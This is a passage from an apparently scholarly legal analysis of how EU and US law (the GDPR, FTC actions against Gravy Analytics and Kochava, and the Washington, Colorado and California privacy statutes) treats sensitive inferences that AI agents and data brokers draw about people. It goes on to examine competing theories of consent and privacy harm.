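There is little case law on AI output, and it mostly concerns false statements generated by chatbots rather than agents inferring traits. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the claim was false, so he could not reasonably have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage. In Germany, however, the Hamburg Regional Court issued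 an interim order against xAI in September 2025 over a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted publicly about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

OpenAI's defence would be less convincing for an agent that sends a lender the label "likely in financial difficulty", because the label reaches the lender's software without a warning and the lender buys such labels in order to act on them. The applicant would still have to show that the label was false, which is difficult if it only expresses a probability.

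### Product liability and the abandoned AI directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive will rarely help with a sensitive inference. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used professionally. According to its preamble, an infringement of privacy or an act of discrimination does not trigger liability by itself. UI's annoyance would not qualify. Someone who developed diagnosed depression after an agent revealed his sexuality to his family might have a claim, if he could prove that the agent was defective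 and had caused his illness. The same is true of a diabetic whose agent wrongly inferred that she was healthy and planned a dangerous diet for her.

One might also argue that an agent corrupts data when it replaces a correct entry in a user's records with a false inference. The argument is harder to make if the agent adds a false entry, because the existing data are intact.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

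The directive would have helped people in UI's position connect a company's mistake to a false label, but they would still have had to prove that the label harmed them. Article 82 of the GDPR already makes a controller liable for damage from unlawful processing unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. Losing the directive's help with causation therefore matters less than losing its help with access to evidence, particularly for claims outside the GDPR.

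### Three claimants

Suppose an agent infers from orders for glucose test strips that its user has diabetes, and its developer never obtained explicit consent. The agent might send that conclusion to a travel insurer, which then charges the user more, or it might only store it. Three users could sue:

| | Has diabetes, insurer informed | Healthy, insurer informed | Conclusion stored, nobody else saw it |
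|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement | No explicit consent | No explicit consent, and inaccurate data | No explicit consent |
| Damage she could prove | Distress at the exposure, perhaps the higher price | The higher price, distress at the false label | Distress after finding the entry |
| Main difficulty | The insurer might have learned of her illness anyway | Proving that the label caused the higher price | Proving that she suffered any damage |
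| Defamation | No, because the conclusion is true | Possible, if it harmed her reputation | No, because nobody else saw it |

The user with diabetes may have the most to lose from exposure, but she has fewer ways to claim than the healthy user. If the insurer lawfully asks every customer about diabetes, the developer can argue that she would have paid the higher price anyway. She can still claim for distress, regardless of the price and even though the agent's inference was correct.

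The healthy user can get a doctor's certificate and ask the insurer what it would have charged without the label. If it would have charged €200 less, she has a clear financial loss, which is easier to prove than a feeling. But she has to disclose real health information to refute the guess.

When an agent's conclusion about a user stays in storage, she is in UI's position. She has no distress to prove until she discovers the entry, and she will probably never sue if she never asks for her data. Once she knows, she can claim for her upset, and perhaps for a fear that the developer will use the entry later. That fear is better founded if the developer shares stored memories about users with advertisers than if it deletes the entry when she complains.

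The agent may also have used the conclusion without writing it down, so she may find no entry. She could still argue that the developer needed explicit consent to process the orders themselves, because the CJEU treats an order for a medicine as health data. That might prove an infringement, but she would have to show that her distress came from the processing of her orders and not from a suspicion about what the agent had concluded.

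## United States: location-data orders and state laws on inferred health

Claims like UI's depend on a general data protection law, which the United States lacks at the federal level. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. Since 2022 the FTC has used the ban on unfair practices against companies that trade in people's location data, and in 2024 it directly challenged the sale of sensitive inferences. Several states have also passed privacy laws that explicitly cover inferences.

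### How a visit became an audience segment

Gravy Analytics, a company in Virginia, bought location data from suppliers that had obtained them from phone apps, advertising auctions or other brokers. It claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, a complaint announced in December 2024, describes how the company turned these signals into conclusions about people:

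1. Each signal contained a phone's advertising identifier, the time and a position accurate to about a metre.
2. Gravy's employees drew the outlines of buildings by hand, so that software could match a signal to a particular church or clinic.
3. For a chosen place or event, Gravy listed the identifiers of the phones that had been there.
4. It gave the list a label and sold it to companies that wanted to reach such people. The trade calls a labelled list of this kind an audience segment.

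Gravy offered more than 1,100 segments. Some, such as "Early Risers", were harmless, but "New Parents/Expecting" included people who had gone to childbirth classes or breastfeeding groups, and "Likely Republican Voter" included people who had attended Republican events. For one customer, Gravy listed the phones that had visited particular churches, sorted by number of visits. For another, it identified people who had attended events about breast cancer. Customers could also look up a single phone and see all its labels. Gravy claimed to have labelled over 250 million phones.

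Gravy called its location data "deterministic", which fairly describes where a phone was but not why its owner went there. Midwives and grandmothers also go to childbirth classes, and many people at a breast cancer event are there to raise money. The complaint does not report how often the labels were wrong.

Gravy had little reason to think that the owners of these phones had agreed to any of this. One app asked users for their location under the heading "Let's get you some cash" and promised to show them nearby offers, without mentioning data brokers. Another supplier told Gravy that its users had agreed to transfers to named companies. Gravy knew it was not one of them but kept using the data.

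### The unfairness test

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* quotes these three conditions from the statute.

The complaint against Gravy lists the loss of privacy as an injury in itself, along with the risk of stigma, discrimination and violence. It cites a Catholic priest who had to resign after a group used phone location data to discover that he had visited gay venues. It also cites a broker that identified women whose phones had been in or near clinic waiting rooms, put them in a segment called "abortion-minded women" and sent them advertisements about abortion and its alternatives. Both examples show how such data can be used, but neither involved Gravy,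 so they are not evidence of what its customers did.

People could not avoid the injury because they had never heard of Gravy. On benefits, the FTC argued that Gravy could have left out sensitive places and sensitive segments at a reasonable cost. That is a good argument for leaving out churches and clinics, but it works for the sensitive segments only if nobody gains much from them.

The FTC's case against Kochava, an Idaho data company, tested whether a loss of privacy counts as substantial injury. The FTC alleged that Kochava sold location data together with information such as names, home addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). The FTC sued in August 2022. In May 2023 Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint because it contained too few facts, but allowed the FTC to file another. Hogan Lovells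 concluded that courts would be sceptical of general claims about what third parties might infer from location data.

The amended complaint described the data in more detail, and in February 2024 Winmill let it proceed. MediaPost's *Kochava Must Face FTC Privacy Charges, Judge Confirms* quotes his reasons. Kochava allegedly supplied people's religious and political affiliations, marital status and economic status along with their past locations. Winmill held that an invasion of privacy on that scale could plausibly be a substantial injury. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n)* disputes this reading of the statute.

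The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) calls the FTC's two theories of harm, invasion of privacy and exposure to later mistreatment, "somewhat novel". Judge Winmill had decided only that the allegations would support a case if true, and the parties settled before the FTC had to prove them.

### Whether the data or the conclusion is unfair

The FTC brought three charges against Gravy: selling data about visits to sensitive places, failing to take reasonable steps to check that people had consented, and selling "sensitive inferences" about medical conditions, politics and religion. The two Republican commissioners disagreed with each other about the third charge. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, the three Democrats who then formed the majority, supported a similar charge in a parallel case against another broker, Mobilewalla.

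Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted the first two charges and rejected the third. In his view, Section 5 can require consent before a company collects and sells someone's location, but it does not limit the conclusions a company draws from lawfully obtained data. He compared brokers to private investigators, who may watch a man enter a hospital and sell a client the conclusion that he is ill, but may not extort information about his condition from hospital staff.

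The comparison is weak because the scale is different. An investigator follows one person at a time for a paying client, and the cost protects almost everyone else from being followed. Gravy could label anyone whose phone was in its data.

Ferguson's position is less permissive than the comparison suggests. He would treat a conclusion like the data behind it and require a company to have adequate consent to use and sell either. Someone who shared her location to find discounts has not agreed to appear on a list of expectant mothers, so he would still consider selling that list unlawful. The dispute matters more for a company that obtained its data properly, as a supermarket does when it records its own sales.

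Ferguson also objected that the FTC had no principled way to decide which traits are sensitive. The complaints treated attendance at a protest, a public act, as sensitive but left out gun ownership, which many Americans consider private. Solove has a related objection to legal lists of sensitive data. Ferguson argued that Congress should make such choices. This is a fair criticism of an agency that has only the word "unfair" to guide it, but it has less force against a state legislature that writes its own list.

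Holyoak (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that she voted for the third charge on narrow grounds. Gravy's segments revealed the religious, political and medical activities of people who had not agreed to this or even heard of the company. But she denied that sorting people by sensitive traits is always unlawful. An advertiser could use a list of women over 50 with breast cancer to promote a proven treatment or a fraudulent one, and she thought the FTC should pursue the fraud. She also criticised the complaint for not explaining how general segments such as "New Parents" put anyone at significant risk of concrete harm. A list of pregnant shoppers could therefore have divided the commissioners who supported the charge.

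### What Gravy and Kochava have to do

The FTC published a draft of its *Decision and Order* against Gravy with the complaint. The following month, the FTC (2025) made the order final by a vote of five to none. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which would settle the Kochava case, reached the court on 4 May 2026. Neither company admitted the allegations.

| | Gravy Analytics | Kochava |
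|---|---|---|
| Sensitive places | Medical and religious sites, schools and childcare, shelters, military sites, prisons, union offices, ethnic associations | Medical and religious sites, schools and childcare, shelters, military and federal law enforcement sites |
| Data on visits to these places | No sale, disclosure or use | No sale or disclosure |
| Old location data collected without consent | Delete, anonymise or make non-sensitive | Anonymise or make non-sensitive |
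| Inferences from those old data, such as segments | Delete, anonymise or make non-sensitive | Not mentioned |
| Length of the order | At least 20 years | 10 years |

Both orders let the company handle data on a sensitive visit if it deals directly with the person, has her express consent and uses the data for a service she asked for. Kochava's data subsidiary and Gravy must also check whether their suppliers obtained consent, and stop using location data if they cannot confirm consent. Norway's regulator imposed a similar duty on Xandr, although Ferguson stressed that American brokers need only take reasonable steps.

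Gravy's order is the more useful precedent for inferences because it requires the company to destroy segments along with the data behind them. It is weaker on future inferences because it permits Gravy to convert data about a sensitive visit into data that no longer reveal a location. The drafters may have been thinking of blurred coordinates, but the label "expecting" does not reveal a location either. Read literally, the order might let Gravy create that label from a clinic visit if it had a record of the person's consent to the use of her location. The FTC could still bring a new case if it thought selling the label was unfair.

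The Kochava order covers only the location data. This is consistent with the view of Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, that the agency should regulate consent for the data but not the conclusions drawn from it. However, this is only one settlement, and the companies had different businesses. An article for the Yale Journal on Regulation describes the settlement as final and argues that it leaves gaps. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) takes it as a sign that precise location data collected without adequate consent are still an enforcement priority.

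No court has ruled on the charge about selling inferences. The orders bind only the companies named in them, so another company can contest the FTC's theory from the beginning.

### Washington: inferring as a form of collecting

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not most shops and apps. Washington State passed its My Health My Data Act in 2023 to fill that gap. The Act's definitions, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010*, cover inferred data. "Consumer health data" includes information about someone's health that a company derives from non-health information by means "including algorithms or machine learning", and the definition of "collect" includes to "infer" or "derive" such data.

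The Act is effective against inferences because it defines "collect" broadly. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.373 RCW* (2023) allows a company to collect health data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something they requested. Inferring counts as collecting, so the company needs one of these justifications before it infers anything about a person's health. Accepting general terms of use is not consent. Sharing the data normally requires a separate consent, and selling them requires a signed authorisation.

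*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, applies the Act to shopping. It names the "pregnancy prediction score" from the Target story as protected health data. A record of buying toilet paper is normally not health data, and neither is a record of buying non-prescription medicine unless the company infers something about the buyer's health from it.

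EU law treats the medicine differently, because under *Lindenapotheke* the order can be health data even if nobody draws a conclusion from it. Washington's rule lets an ordinary shop sell cough syrup without asking for consent, but its test depends on conclusions actually drawn, which makes it hard to enforce against an agent.

The Act probably also covers false inferences. It applies when a company processes information to "associate or identify" a consumer with health data, and a company that labels a woman pregnant when she isn't has still associated her with a pregnancy.

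Unlike most American privacy statutes, the Act lets individuals sue. They sue under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which treats a violation of the health data law as an unfair practice but requires claimants to prove injury to their "business or property". A woman who paid more for insurance because of an inferred illness could meet that requirement. UI, who was insulted by a rating that nobody else had seen, probably could not. He would have a better claim under the GDPR, which compensates distress.

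The first suit under the Act was filed on 10 February 2025, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). Cassaundra Maxwell sued Amazon on behalf of herself and others over data that Amazon allegedly collected through software in other companies' apps. News From The States quotes the complaint as referring to biometric data and to locations that could indicate an attempt to obtain health services. Amazon denied the allegations and said it forbids app publishers to send it such data and discards any it receives by accident. Proskauer's *My Health, My Dollar* (2025) calls this the first major lawsuit under the Act.

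The case had produced no ruling on the Act's scope by late May 2025, when Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* listed a report that lawyers were still waiting for a court to interpret the Act for the first time. Even a ruling for Maxwell might not settle much about inference, because the Act separately covers precise location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health care. She therefore does not have to show that Amazon concluded anything about her.

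### Colorado: consent, or deletion within a day

Colorado's privacy law covers more traits than Washington's. Its rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's race or ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The list does not include political views or finances. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2025), a set of proposed amendments, gives the example of browsing data, which may not be sensitive in general but become sensitive when a company infers a person's sexual orientation from them.

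The Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data* requires consent for such inferences, with one exception for people over 13. A company can do without consent only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context and from her relationship with the company.
- The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
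- It does not pass the inference to anyone else, including its own processors and affiliates.
- It uses the data and the inference only for the purpose it expressly disclosed.

The company must also describe these inferences and its deletion schedule in its privacy notice, and record how it verifies deletion. It therefore has to know beforehand what kinds of inference it will make.

Suppose someone asks a restaurant app for halal places open after sunset. The app might infer that he is Muslim, use that inference to rank the results, and delete it an hour later. It might not need his consent for this, because a reasonable customer would see why the app was considering religion. If it kept the inference to improve next week's suggestions, it would need his consent.

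The ban on sharing inferences with processors makes the exception almost useless for many AI agents. A company often runs its agent on another firm's model or servers, and that firm will usually be its processor. If the inference passes through the processor's system, the exception seems unavailable even if both companies delete the inference within minutes. An agent that runs entirely on the user's phone might qualify, but not if it stores the inference for more than a day.

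Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also points out that a company cannot easily notify people who have never used its service, or ask for their consent. Her example is a home assistant that notices a user's spouse coming home late and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. The spouse may never have seen a privacy notice. Any consent rule faces this problem, and Colorado's exception does not solve it, because the exception's main condition depends on the person's relationship with the company.

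Individuals cannot sue under Colorado's law. The state's Attorney General and its district attorneys enforce it.

### California: a right to see the profile

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that people can ask to see such inferences, even if the company generated them itself or derived them from public records.

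The opinion excludes inferences that a company does not use for a profile. For instance, a shop might work out a customer's full postal code from her address to deliver a parcel. The shop does not have to disclose the postal code as an inference, because it was not trying to predict anything about her character or habits.

Bonta also concluded that the Act does not require a company to reveal its algorithm, but that a company withholding an inference as a trade secret has to justify doing so. A customer can therefore learn that a shop has classified her as pregnant without learning how. Courts can treat the opinion as persuasive, but it does not bind them.

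Consumers can see an inference more easily than they can have it deleted. The Act's right to deletion covers information that a company collected *from* the consumer, but an inference comes from the company's own analysis. If a customer has her purchase history deleted, the shop could argue that it may keep the score it computed from that history. The European right to erasure is more favourable to her because it does not depend on where the data came from.

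California gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, including information about health, religion and sexual orientation. People can tell a company to limit its use of this information to what is needed for the service and a few other purposes, but the company does not generally need their consent to use it. The right to limit use does not apply if the company collects or processes the information "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer".

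The right to limit therefore doesn't apply when a pharmacy reads a prescription to fill it, but does apply when a pharmacy studies prescriptions to find customers who might buy a diet plan. The test depends on the company's purpose, an approach the Court of Justice rejected for Article 9. As with the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation, an agent's developer could argue that any conclusion about a user's religion was incidental. That argument would be less convincing if the agent used the conclusion to choose what to recommend next.

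The Attorney General and the state privacy agency enforce these rules. Individuals can sue over certain data breaches, but not over an inference.

### One pregnancy score under four regimes

Suppose a supermarket chain computes a customer's pregnancy score from loyalty card purchases such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements. It uses the score to send the customer coupons, and later sells a list of high scorers to a nappy manufacturer. The chain is large enough for all three state laws to apply, and the customer has agreed only to its general terms.

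| Regime | Is the score covered? | Sending her coupons | Selling the list | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness test | Only if the practice meets all three conditions | Probably lawful | Possibly unfair, but no court has decided | The FTC |
| Washington | Yes, as consumer health data | Needs her consent | Needs her signed authorisation | The Attorney General, and the customer if she can prove injury to business or property |
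| Colorado | Yes, as a sensitive data inference | Needs her consent | Needs her consent | The Attorney General and district attorneys |
| California | Yes, as personal information | Allowed after notice, until she limits it | Allowed after notice, until she opts out | The Attorney General and the privacy agency |

In Washington, the chain would have trouble arguing that she requested the coupons. She may have joined the loyalty scheme for discounts, but the chain can offer those without inferring whether she is pregnant.

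In Colorado, the shop could try to use the exception by computing the score at the till, printing a coupon and deleting the score the same day. This would probably fail because it would not be obvious to a shopper buying lotion that the shop was checking for pregnancy. Saving the score to build a list for the manufacturer would rule out the exception anyway.

The FTC would find the coupons hard to challenge. Unlike Gravy, the chain deals with the customer directly and obtained the purchase records lawfully. Selling the list is closer to what Gravy did. The FTC would have to show that being on a list for nappy advertisements is a substantial injury, and whether it could do so might depend on who else could buy the list. An employer that wanted to avoid hiring pregnant women could do far more harm with it than a nappy manufacturer.

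If the customer is not pregnant and buys the lotion for eczema, the state laws probably still cover the score, because none of them expressly requires an inference to be true. In California, she could ask to see the score and have it corrected, since the Act includes a right to correct inaccurate personal information.

A pregnancy test in the basket could change the result in Washington, because the Act covers information about seeking reproductive health products. The purchase record itself may then be health data, even before anyone computes a score. If the basket holds only lotion and supplements, all three state laws apply mainly because the chain inferred a pregnancy. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, those purchases might count as health data even without that inference if they pointed to a pregnancy strongly enough.

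### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment may limit how far American law can regulate inferences. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law about pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies bought these records and sold reports to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used the reports to decide how to approach each doctor. The law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. The Court held that this violated freedom of speech because creating and sharing information is speech, and Vermont had restricted it based on its content and who was speaking.

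A supermarket could make the same argument about a pregnancy score, which is information it created and wants to communicate to a manufacturer. Washington and Colorado restrict the score because of its subject, since they would not object to a score for liking coffee. A consent rule does not necessarily save a law, because Vermont's law had one. Ferguson made a different argument, about what Congress had authorised the FTC to do rather than what the Constitution permits.

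The best reply is that Vermont's law was unusually one-sided. It let researchers, insurers and others use the same records, and the legislature had openly wanted to weaken the marketing of expensive brand-name drugs. The Court indicated that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, and it cited HIPAA as an example. Washington's Act comes closer to that model. It applies to businesses generally, whatever their purpose for the data, and does not favour one side of a commercial dispute. But it exempts government agencies and some research, so an opponent could still argue that it discriminates between speakers.

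Courts have also given less protection to information that interests only a buyer and a seller. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that stopped the credit agency Trans Union from selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. Those lists closely resemble the supermarket's list of pregnant customers. But the ruling came ten years before *Sorrell*, and the Supreme Court has not decided how to reconcile the two.

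Washington's rule against drawing a health inference without consent raises a harder question than its rule against selling one. The supermarket might argue that its analysis is a form of thought, for which the state cannot require permission. The state could answer that software scoring millions of customers is a business process, and that the supermarket has not spoken until it tells someone the result. The state's argument seems stronger to the extent that the law regulates what companies do to identifiable customers and leaves them free to study buying patterns in general. California's right of access is less exposed to the supermarket's objection, because the supermarket can draw any conclusion it likes and only has to show it to the customer.

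## Whether consent can cover an unforeseen conclusion

Washington and Colorado generally require consent before a company infers something about a customer's health, and explicit consent is the exception most businesses need under Article 9. These rules assume that somebody can describe the conclusion to the customer before she agrees to it. In his October 2026 essay, Solove argues that AI has made this assumption untenable. His argument about consent has five steps:

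1. Privacy laws leave people to decide whether to share their data.
2. People decide on the basis of a notice, which describes the data a company collects.
3. AI can combine those data and derive facts that the notice did not mention.
4. Researchers keep discovering new things that AI can infer, so nobody can list them all in advance.
5. Someone who agrees to the collection has therefore not agreed to the conclusions.

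Solove makes a parallel argument about lists of sensitive data. If a law protects only explicit data about sensitive traits, a company can infer those traits from ordinary data instead. If the law also protects the ordinary data, it becomes nearly impossible to say which data are not sensitive. He concludes that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether or not they recognise inferences.

As evidence, he cites an overview of 327 studies that together inferred traits ranging from religion to social class. The results vary in strength. One study inferred drug use from Facebook Likes with 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. These studies show that many traits can be inferred from some data, which is enough to support the argument about consent. The argument about lists requires more evidence, because it depends on what share of ordinary data is revealing.

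His main example, Target, does not illustrate the fourth step, because Pole knew he was computing pregnancy scores and Target could have mentioned them in its notice. An AI agent is a better example because its developer may not know what it will conclude. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) compares using AI to delegating a task, since the user does not control or observe each action and the system itself may determine what data it needs.

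A lack of valid consent has different legal effects in Europe and America. Under the GDPR, a user has not consented if nobody told her that an agent might infer her illness, so the company needs another exception. Where American law only lets her opt out, the company can often go ahead, because she is unlikely to object to an inference she doesn't know about.

A company might try to cover unforeseen conclusions with a broader notice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), Solove describes how the video company Zoom changed its terms in 2023 to let it use certain data "for any purpose", including training AI, and backed down after the public noticed. He compares such consent to a blank cheque. He also thinks that asking people to opt in does little to help. One study he cites found that making people click "I agree" raised readership of the terms by only 1%, and another estimated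 that reading every privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year.

### People who never agreed to anything

Consent is weaker still when the data come from somebody else. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) describes how organisations use data about some people to draw conclusions about others. Target did this when Pole applied the pattern he found among members of its baby registry to women who had told Target nothing. A shopper could not prevent this inference by staying off the registry, because other women could still join it.

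Some people have not even supplied the ordinary data. PRIVA-SEE inferred the woman's pregnancy from an "ultrasound" entry in a relative's calendar, though she had never dealt with the system. IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* calls this the problem of "consent without contact" and raises the question of whether an inference from a friend's profile makes someone legally identifiable. If the calendar names her, she is probably identifiable under the GDPR, but the company may still have no way to reach her.

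Solow-Niederman thinks privacy law focuses too much on the individual and the company that collects that person's data. She argues that it should also consider the organisations that analyse the data, which may be different companies, and how collectors and analysts depend on each other. A regulator could then restrict what an analyst does with a pattern without waiting for each person to object. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of her draft, Ohm (2021) points out that inference can also be science, and that she leaves to later work some hard questions about how to separate scientific inferences from harmful ones. A hospital that learns from past patients' records which new patients are at risk of sepsis also draws conclusions about people who did not supply the original data.

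### Regulating use, harm and risk

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues that the law should make protections proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and sharing data, rather than basing them on the kind of data a company holds. He says a regulator cannot determine from the data alone how much protection people need.

Under this approach, a restaurant could take a booking for sunset during Ramadan without special permission, because reserving a table harms nobody. A lender that used the same booking to score the customer would face strict duties. The approach would also cover an inference that someone is short of money, which Article 9 omits, but would not restrict the florist who takes an anniversary order. Aggarwal (2024) supports a similar focus on harmful uses because restricting inferences themselves could prevent future benefits, though she thinks this focus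 may suit some sectors better than others.

The main drawback of regulating by risk is that it is less predictable. A pharmacist can look up whether health is on a list of sensitive data, but has to judge how risky a use is, and a regulator may later disagree. Solove acknowledges several of the difficulties. Most laws let companies assess their own risks, which gives them a reason to find few. Requiring companies to publish the assessments would expose careless work, but they might then write for the public instead of recording their real concerns. Regulatory review before a system's release starts to resemble licensing, but a later review may come after people have been harmed. These problems are harder to solve for a general-purpose agent because nobody knows every task its users will give it.

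Enforcement is also difficult if a claimant has to prove harm. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) discusses legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's complaint that the law accepts privacy's intrinsic value in theory but not in practice. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), for example, the credit agency TransUnion had flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals because their names resembled names on it. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages over these alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside the company had seen it. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (Grant, 2026) observes more generally that the law does not consistently treat drawing an inference as harmful.

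A regulator that can act on risk avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't have to wait for an injured person to bring a claim. But it still has to decide which risks count. Solove quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's concern that risk regulation is poorly suited to "unquantifiable and contested individualized harms". UI's anger at his FPÖ rating is an example of such a harm. Solove welcomes Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed duty to justify inferences, but calls it "far from enough".

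### The reply that AI cannot infer everything

The case for abandoning lists of sensitive data is strongest if AI can infer anything from anything. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, dispute that it can. They use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on categories of data because one accepts that AI can infer "everything from everything", and they cite Solove's earlier article in describing this attitude among scholars.

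Their main idea is "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex trait to fit data that are easy to get but tell us little about it. They find it at three stages of building a model:

- **Collecting data.** Developers use whatever they have, such as every available detail of a social media profile, without first explaining why it should bear on something like political orientation.
- **Labelling.** A model learns from labels that people assigned. When workers sort photographs by race, for example, they choose from a fixed set of categories, and a majority vote usually settles disagreements. The model then learns the vote as if it were a fact.
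- **Testing.** Developers treat a high accuracy score as proof, but nobody can say how high is high enough. One model guessed Americans' party from their faces with 72% accuracy.

One study they criticise paid online workers to complete a questionnaire about depression, classified them as depressed or healthy from their answers, and found that the two groups' Instagram photographs differed in colour. A clinician would use such a questionnaire alongside interviews and a medical history. The study therefore linked colours to questionnaire scores, a much weaker result than detecting depression.

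Engelmann and Nissenbaum also criticise chains of inferences. A phone's motion sensor might suggest that its owner is walking, and the way she walks might suggest her mood. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both steps would be right only 64% of the time.

These are good reasons to distrust claims about faces and photograph colours. They matter less for an agent that reads the name of a medicine in a calendar, because the medicine is obviously connected with illness. A pattern can also be accurate without anyone understanding it. For example, a shop could find most of its diabetic customers through an unexplained correlation. Bad inferences can also hurt people, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum recognise.

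They accept that inference remains a serious problem for laws that depend on data types alone. Their answer is contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means the appropriate flow of information. Judging a flow requires specifying whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. A patient may properly share a diagnosis with her doctor in confidence, but the doctor may not properly pass it to the patient's employer. HIPAA already works partly like this, because it regulates who may receive health information and what they may do with it.

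If they are right, categories remain useful as one of the five factors. A court could keep the Article 9 list and ask whether the data, in context, really bear on the trait, much as the CJEU did with the pharmacy orders and the doping bans. This would weaken Solove's claim that lists of sensitive data are unworkable, but it would barely affect his argument about consent, because a single conclusion the person didn't expect is enough to make their consent inadequate.

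### Whether inferring a truth wrongs anyone

Solove assumes that a company wrongs people if it learns something they did not agree to reveal. But the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that one person can violate another's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, though not simply by knowing something about him. Her argument suggests that a company that obtained purchase records properly is free to draw conclusions from them. Similarly, a neighbour who sees a hospital taxi call next door every Tuesday does nothing wrong by concluding that the man who lives there is ill.

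By contrast, Solove argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that a person has no reason to care whether a company gathered a fact about her or generated it, because either way the company knows something she did not agree to disclose. A retailer that correctly infers her illness learns much the same thing as it would from reading her medical file.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) relies on contextual integrity instead. In its example, a lender's agent infers from a customer's name and address that she is a woman in a small town. The study calls this an information flow that she "did not initiate and could not have refused". But a flow needs a sender and a recipient, and the lender already had the data and shared the conclusion with nobody. Contextual integrity therefore explains why it can be wrong to disclose a conclusion more easily than why it can be wrong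 to draw one.

Solove's argument is too broad because it also applies to the neighbour, who ends up knowing about the illness too. Thomson's seems to permit too much, because it would let a company search millions of lawfully obtained records for people who are ill. The neighbour can hardly avoid noticing the taxi, whereas the company sets out to discover what people have kept to themselves and records what it finds. Deliberate, recorded inference can plausibly wrong someone even if the conclusion is true and the data were lawfully obtained. An agent that happens to reach a conclusion during another task is more like the neighbour, until it saves the conclusion or acts on it.

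### Four designs for consent

Suppose a woman asks an agent to organise a dinner for her colleagues. Her calendar shows an hour in a church hall every Tuesday evening, she regularly orders alcohol-free beer, and she has searched for advice on sleeping after giving up drink. The agent could infer that she is recovering from alcohol dependence. It could use this to avoid booking a wine bar, or embarrass her by explaining the choice to the restaurant. A law or a developer could require her consent at different points, or ban the inference altogether.

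| Design | What the agent asks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at collection | At setup, whether it may read her records and draw conclusions from them | One question covers every task | She cannot know what she is agreeing to |
| Consent before inferring | Whether it may consider her health when planning the dinner | If she refuses, it should never reach the conclusion | It may have reached the conclusion before asking |
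| Consent before use or disclosure | Whether it may avoid wine bars because she seems to be in recovery | She knows exactly what she is agreeing to | The conclusion already exists |
| A ban that consent cannot lift | Nothing | Nobody can pressure her into agreeing | The agent cannot make a helpful inference even if she wants one |

Consent given when data is collected can cover conclusions the developer foresees. For example, the developer could ask during setup whether the agent may infer a user's dietary needs to choose restaurants. That wording would not cover an inference that the user is dependent on alcohol, and wording broad enough to cover it would be close to Zoom's "any purpose".

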